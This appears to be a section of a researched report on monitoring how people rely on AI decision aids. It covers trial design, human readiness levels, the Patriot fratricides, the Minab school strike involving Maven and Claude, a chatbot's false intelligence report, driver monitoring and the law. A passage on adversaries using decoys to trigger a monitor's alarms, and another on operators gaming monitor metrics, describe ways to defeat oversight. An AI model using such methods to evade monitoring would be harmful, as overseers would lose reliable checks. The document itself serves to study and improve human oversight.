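The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation brings *n* to 64. Two groups therefore need 128 teams, or 384 people in teams of three. The researchers can't count the 384 people as separate results, because the members of a team share one score.

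The four groups in the earlier comparison would need 256 teams in total. Allowing for three separate tests against the monitor raises this to about 344 teams, or more than 1,000 people. The comparison with the permanent display is likely to be the hardest because the difference is smaller. Detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 252 teams per group.

Researchers can reduce the number of teams they need by scoring each team before the trial. If scores before and during the trial have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score roughly halves the number needed, to 33 teams per group. Running more missions with the same teams also helps, but less than adding new teams does.

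With 20 teams per group, a trial has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation. Any significant result would also overstate that improvement, because the observed difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. With 30 people per group, the Socratic trial could reliably detect effects of about 0.74 standard deviations if the analysis counts each person once.

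Small studies are still useful for finding confusing messages, estimating how much scores vary and detecting very large effects, such as the collapse in the chess study, but they can't show that a monitor has no effect. With ten teams per group, the 95% interval extends nearly one standard deviation either side of the observed difference, so an observed difference of zero would be compatible with a large benefit or serious harm.

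### When a good result misleads

People may pay attention to a monitor because it is new. If so, the gain should shrink from week to week as people respond to fewer of its messages, a decline that a one-afternoon trial can't detect. Crews that start later should show the same early rise and decline, which would distinguish novelty from an event that affected the whole unit.

Operators can also learn to satisfy the monitor's measure without doing better work. Suppose the monitor flags anyone whose final answers match the aid's on more than 90% of images. The analyst matches it on 96% of clear images and could avoid the flag by changing six of those matching answers per hundred images. Almost all of the changed answers had been right, so accuracy would fall from 90% to about 84% even as the monitor's measure improved. The sign of this behaviour is a better score on that measure with no gain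 on images with known answers, so those images shouldn't count towards the monitor's score.

Direct evidence on operators gaming a monitor is scarce. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) comes closest. In its experiment with 180 people, a new incentive scheme significantly reduced over-reliance, but the paper also warns that badly designed incentives can distort behaviour and lower performance. This warning applies to monitors once supervisors use the scores to judge people, because the scores then act as incentives.

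To find out whether a gain depends on the monitor, the unit has to switch it off for some crews. If those crews keep the gain, they have probably learned something. If they fall back to the level of crews that never had a monitor, the monitor helps only while it is running, which may be acceptable if it is reliable. A fall below that level suggests they have lost a skill, which matters most where the monitor could fail at the same time as other systems.

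The most serious problem is that analysts may rely too much on the monitor itself, treating its silence as proof that the aid is working and no longer looking at the pictures. To detect this, researchers can stage a failure that the monitor is known to miss, then compare monitored analysts with others who have never had a monitor. If the monitored analysts do worse, they have been relying on the monitor's silence.

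The monitor can still help overall if it catches enough foggy hours. Suppose analysts score 80% in foggy hours when it raises an alarm, 60% when it misses the fog and 67% when they have no monitor. Their average in foggy hours is then 78% with a monitor that catches 90% of those hours, but 66% with one that catches 30%, which is worse than having no monitor. Before counting false alarms, the monitor improves the average only if it catches more than 35% of foggy hours.

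### Human readiness levels

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity on a scale from 1 to 9, called technology readiness levels, but this scale doesn't cover whether people can use the technology. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) developed a matching scale that does, called human readiness levels. The US military adopted it in August 2025 (Department of Defense, *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025).

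Levels 1 to 3 cover research and requirements, levels 4 to 6 cover demonstrations, and levels 7 to 9 cover full-scale testing and use. The tests of a monitor fit the scale roughly as follows, with invented conditions for moving on:

| Test | Nearest level | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and simulated teams | 4 | On new analysts, a false alarm in at most one clear shift in four |
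| People in a simulator | 5–6 | Better results than with a permanent display, and at most one point lost in clear weather |
| Silent trial | Part of 7 | No more false alarms than in replay, and no gaps in the data |
| Limited use | 7–8 | Higher accuracy on images with known answers, and no extra loss when the monitor misses a failure |
| Regular use | 9 | Continued checks of how people perform |

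Level 7 requires tests of people using the system, so a silent trial covers only part of it. A revision that HFES (2023) put out for comment would also rule out relying on convenient participants, such as students or the design team, from level 5 upwards. Under the revision, a successful trial with students would leave a military monitor at level 4.

The scale is most useful for showing when the software is more mature than the evidence about people. A draft of HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021) rates the risk from such a gap. If the human level is one below the technology level, the risk is moderate up to technology level 5 and high from level 6, because the design is then about to become fixed. A monitor whose software already runs in the field (technology level 7) but has been tested only with simulated analysts (human level 4) would be a very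 high risk.

*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) proposes that every readiness level for an AI system should have both a technical and a human condition. The analyst's monitor would have to both detect fog in time and send messages that analysts understand and use well. The paper illustrates the method with a system for prioritising maintenance work. It doesn't compare projects that did and didn't follow the method, so it doesn't show that the extra conditions prevent failures.

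The standard also defines the levels without a process for producing the data behind them, as Handley (2025) points out in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*. A unit could therefore claim level 6 after a trial with ten teams. Before the trial starts, the unit should write down the comparison groups, the number of teams and the smallest worthwhile gain.

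A level also applies only to the version that people tested. The National Academies committee wants user tests before each software update, especially if the update changes what people see or how the system behaves. The unit can rerun the recordings whenever the aid or the monitor changes, but if analysts will see different messages, it needs to bring people back into the simulator.

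## Use in defence and other operations

A monitor that passes its tests in a simulator still has to work in military units, where radio links are poor, staff change and an opponent may want it to fail. Some civilian work has similar problems, but military operations usually combine several of them.

### What operations change

In operations, people may learn the outcomes of their decisions late or never. A photograph taken after a strike may show that a building has collapsed but not whether it was the right building. Images with known answers therefore matter even more than in office work, and the unit may have to make them by parking its own vehicles on ground it controls and photographing them.

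When a monitor is silent, its users may not be able to tell whether it has found no problem or lost its link. In foggy hours, the analysts in the earlier example averaged 78% with a good monitor, 60% when they took its silence as reassurance and 67% with no monitor. If the link is down 40% of the time, they average 71% when nobody notices, and 74% when the screen shows that the monitor is offline and they work as they would without one. Running the monitor on the analyst's own workstation would avoid much of the problem.

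Rotating crews can hide slow changes. In the earlier example, dust on the camera lens became detectable only in the ninth week. If crews change every eight weeks and the unit sets a new baseline for each crew, the monitor will never detect the dust. The unit should pass the old baseline to the next crew along with the equipment.

Classified data makes faults harder to find. Security rules may keep the monitor's developers from seeing the recordings, or prevent two networks from exchanging records. The unit therefore needs someone with the right clearance who can investigate false alarms.

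An enemy can also create the signals that trigger an alarm. With a CUSUM threshold of 3, six decoys that fool the aid but not the analyst could set off the alarm in under 15 minutes if their images came one after another. If the monitor then hid the aid automatically, the team would be less accurate in clear weather. Checking image contrast would expose the trick, because the images would be as sharp as usual. Camouflage that fools both the analyst and the aid is harder to detect because the two still agree.

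### Decisions to make before use

In a chain of command, the person who sees an alarm may not have the authority to act on it. The unit should settle that before the first shift. For the analyst's unit, the decisions might look like this:

| Decision | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Who receives the alarm? | The analyst at once, and the shift supervisor if the analyst doesn't respond within five minutes |
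| Who may change the aid's role? | The analyst may hide it on their own screen, and the supervisor may hide it for everyone or restore it |
| What if the monitor fails? | The screen shows that it is offline, and analysts record a first judgement on every image |
| What does the unit log? | Software versions, data available, alarms, who saw them and when, what they did and why |

Sending every alarm to the supervisor first would be slower. If the supervisor takes 20 minutes to respond, an analyst who copies the aid will judge about eight more foggy images in that time and get 1.7 fewer of them right than they would alone. But the supervisor may know that other analysts have the same problem, or that a patrol is about to act on their reports.

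A team can let anyone reduce the AI's role but require permission to increase it. This works when the reduced role is safe, as when a report waits for review. It is less suitable for an AI pilot in fog, because taking away its control could be more dangerous than leaving it in charge for another minute.

The unit also has to practise working without the monitor. A written fallback plan is little use if the crew has never tried it or has too few people to carry it out.

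### The Patriot fratricides of 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can engage them with little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing both crew members of a British Tornado in March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 in April.

The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its Tornado inquiry in 2004. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, using criteria that covered many missiles. The Tornado didn't answer the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had lost power. The battery was operating alone because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Its crew had about a minute to decide and had trained to react quickly and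 trust the system. The inquiry judged that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

In 2005, a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false threats alongside the nine real ones. Not every flight passed a battery, but the ratio shows why a rule designed for heavy missile attacks was dangerous when so many friendly aircraft were flying. The task force described the operating procedure as largely automatic and called for operators to be more involved.

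Before the Tornado appeared, a monitor could have detected that the battery had no link to headquarters and that almost everything in the air was friendly. These warning signs could have justified a stricter rule for firing on lone tracks until the link was working. They couldn't have shown that this track was a Tornado, and waiting for more evidence could have killed the battery's crew if the track had been a missile.

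### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound.

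Officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation told reporters anonymously that the causes of the Iran school strike included old intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to civilian-protection staff and over-reliance on AI. The investigation's report is not public. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times, October 2026) cites sources who expect its release after the US elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. Much of the coverage relies on the same Bloomberg investigation, so repetition of a claim by several outlets is not independent confirmation.

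Maven is an AI system that Palantir, a data analytics company, built for the Pentagon. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), it combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helps to rank the targets. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites multiple sources who say that Claude and other AI tools flagged potential targets in the Iran war. In CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, two sources confirmed that Claude was used, but the Pentagon had not said exactly what Claude did.

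The evidence about the AI's part in the strike varies in strength:

| Claim | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Missile fragments and officials in the investigation | Well supported, although the US has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The military used Maven and Claude in the campaign | Several reports citing people familiar with operations | Well supported, but the details are secret |
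| Staff relied too much on Maven to catch old intelligence | Anonymous officials in the investigation | Alleged until the report is public |
| AI chose the school as a target | No published evidence shows this | Not established |
| People made the final decisions | The US commander's account of the campaign | An official claim that doesn't show how carefully they checked |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting doesn't show an AI system deciding to attack the school. The number of targets AI suggested is also uncertain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts it at roughly 1,000 on the first day, but Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven provided hundreds of strike coordinates and that more than 1,000 targets were hit.

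*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that some former officials reject the emphasis on AI. Military Times adds that they pointed to stale data that people had supplied to Maven. Their view is compatible with the allegation of over-reliance, since people can be responsible for the old data and also wrong to expect the software to catch it.

According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's findings, some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which supplies Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, these staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not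 consider its responsibility.

### What a monitor could have seen at Minab

The clearest warning was an analyst's 2019 note of changes at the site, which The Decoder reports was made in a tool with no connection to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. A monitor with access to only the database would have missed the note too, so access to both systems would have mattered more than good estimates of anyone's trust in Maven.

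The age of the images was another warning. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old images that didn't show the school. Commercial images showed walls separating the site from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. The officials' images would date from about 2019, so they should have shown these features too, unless they were unclear or their reported age is only approximate. A limit on the age of images would therefore have flagged the target, but might not have led anyone to recognise the school.

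A simple rule would have been to send every target with old images to a person who had not worked on it. If a proper review takes two hours, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 250 eight-hour shifts, or ten days for 25 people. If only 5% had old images, reviewing those 50 would take about 13 shifts. We don't know how many targets had old images, and if most did, the rule would have saved little work.

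The monitor could also have recorded how much review each target received. Zee News reports that Maven helped cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and that no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site. The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional process for checking the underlying intelligence. A target with no record of vetting or a civilian-harm review should at least have needed a commander's explicit approval to proceed without them.

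After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The staff seem to have thought they already had something close to this. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies, but that doesn't show how many it misses. Unless it can read the system where the analyst left the 2019 note, it could repeat the same error. Staff might also check less once they know it is running.

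### The false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) described a different kind of failure in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept the ship.

According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified it. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Officials discovered the error only when they examined the report more closely, shortly before the operation to seize the ship.

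Four sources told CNN about the move to intercept the ship. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source said the incident "almost started a war". The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN, and nobody has disclosed what the ship was carrying. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is unclear what checks the report passed or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake.

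Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much. That is plausible, but the analyst's behaviour is too poorly documented to confirm it. The analyst may have checked the answer badly, not checked it at all, or had no way to check it in time.

We can learn more about monitoring from the second use of AI, because a standard report, unlike a chatbot's answer, looks as if another professional has already verified it. A monitor could have kept the cargo claim labelled as chatbot output and blocked any request for an operation until someone had checked the claim against the original manifest. Asking several fresh copies of the chatbot might also have exposed the error, unless they all made the same mistake.

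This comparison matters most for rare and alarming claims. As with alarms for rare degradation, most reports of nuclear components on cargo ships could be false even if the chatbot is usually accurate, because such cargo is so rare. A boarding operation should therefore require separate evidence.

### Driver monitoring

The most widely deployed monitors of people working with automation are in cars. A camera near the steering wheel, often with infrared light, tracks the driver's head, gaze and eyelids. Steering sensors, which detect turning force or the touch of a hand, are a weaker test of attention because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. Even a camera can't show whether a driver looking at the road is thinking about it.

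EU rules required distraction warnings in new car models from July 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn a driver who has looked down for about 3.5 seconds, for example at a phone. At 100 km/h, the car travels 97 metres in that time. In the 2018 Uber crash, such a warning would have come about 2.5 seconds before impact instead of 0.2 seconds.

Warnings usually become more insistent if the driver doesn't respond. A symbol or light may come first, followed by a sound or a vibrating seat. Some cars then slow down, switch on their hazard lights and stop. The analyst's monitor could usefully escalate in the same way, because a false alarm at the first stage does little harm. The last stage requires a safe place to stop, for a car or a drone.

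In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, rated 14 partial automation systems on safeguards such as driver monitoring and escalating alerts. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. These ratings measure design and behaviour in tests, not how many crashes the safeguards prevent.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars after the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, concluded that the controls on Autosteer, Tesla's steering assistance, might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that included more prominent warnings. In April 2024, after crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could then easily reverse. A unit using other monitors has to decide in advance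 who may turn off a warning.

In 2024, IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute reported little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes in the Nissan and BMW cars they studied. The studies assessed the whole assistance package, so they can't show whether driver monitoring itself helped.

There is better evidence that drivers learn to satisfy the sensors. In another IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel. A nudge counts as a response, but it doesn't show that the driver was paying attention to the road.

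### A medical case: performance without the AI

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

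The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, and changes in workload or in the patients may explain some of the decline. The study therefore gives reason to worry about lost skill, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the loss.

A hospital that recorded only AI-assisted results could miss this decline. Detecting it in a single doctor would also be hard, because the study's 19 doctors averaged only about 42 patients each before the AI was introduced and 34 afterwards. A unit that occasionally withholds an aid to test unaided skill will usually have to combine results from several people to draw a conclusion.

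### Current requirements

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The directive also calls for realistic testing, clear feedback on a system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its communications, it must not select and engage targets that no authorised operator has chosen.

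The directive mainly covers weapons, so it does little to govern software that recommends targets to people. This leaves a large gap for monitoring, because a commander can approve every strike and still rely on a target list that nobody has checked properly.

The UK's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, sets rules for dependable AI across defence, including who is accountable and how teams should manage risk over a system's life. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) similarly treats human involvement as part of the whole lifecycle, from design and testing to use and review. On this view, the person who sets the monitor's threshold months before a shift is exercising part of the human control. This is sensible as long as early decisions aren't used to justify weak checks later.

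Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them safely. The Act also requires the organisation using a system to assign oversight to people with suitable competence and authority. A monitor could provide evidence that these people can actually intervene, which a stop button alone can't do.

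The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to a purely military version of the analyst's aid, but it could apply to a civilian system in a high-risk category. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

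### Can people oversee AI-assisted targeting at its current speed?

Those who think that people can still oversee these systems point out that people make the final decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI helped staff to process large amounts of information quickly while people kept the final authority. Maven could in principle improve oversight by leaving staff more time for difficult cases. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the programme that produced Maven, assumed that verification was possible when he told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

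Critics reply that formal authority means little if people have no time or reason to question the recommendation. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough. One source in CNN's report on the ship said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members.

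Defense One (2026) adds the concern that language models weaken analysts' own judgement. It describes the Wharton "cognitive surrender" experiments as showing that people rely on AI even when they know it is wrong, but the experiments didn't record whether participants knew which answers were wrong.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western militaries can't keep their current form of oversight while targeting at machine speed. He wants them to redesign that oversight, agree in advance which judgements must stay human, and use AI to improve those judgements. He distinguishes whether a strike would be lawful from whether it would be wise, given its effects on allies, local people and any eventual settlement. Faster processing may help people judge whether a strike is lawful but still leave them too little time to judge whether it is wise.

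Minab is weaker evidence about speed than either side suggests. The target record had been wrong for years, and slower reviews hadn't corrected it. But the rushed planning left less time to catch an old error, and the number of strikes made every such error more dangerous. More than 1,000 strikes in 24 hours averages about one every 86 seconds, but staff had prepared at least some of the targets earlier, so that interval isn't the time they had to review each one.

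Supporters of the present system could use monitoring to test their claim that reviewers' final authority provides reliable protection. In an exercise with no connection to real weapons, the unit could plant 20 faulty targets among ordinary ones and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject only five, the 95% interval for their true rejection rate is about 11–47%, which would be strong evidence against the claim.

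A monitor could address critics' concerns by limiting the pace of targeting to what people can review. Suppose 20 people with ten hours each have to review 1,000 proposed targets between them, which allows 12 minutes per target. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, they can complete 400, and the monitor could hold the other 600 targets until someone has time. A commander might still decide that an urgent threat can't wait. The log would then show who made that decision, which checks were missing and why they went ahead.
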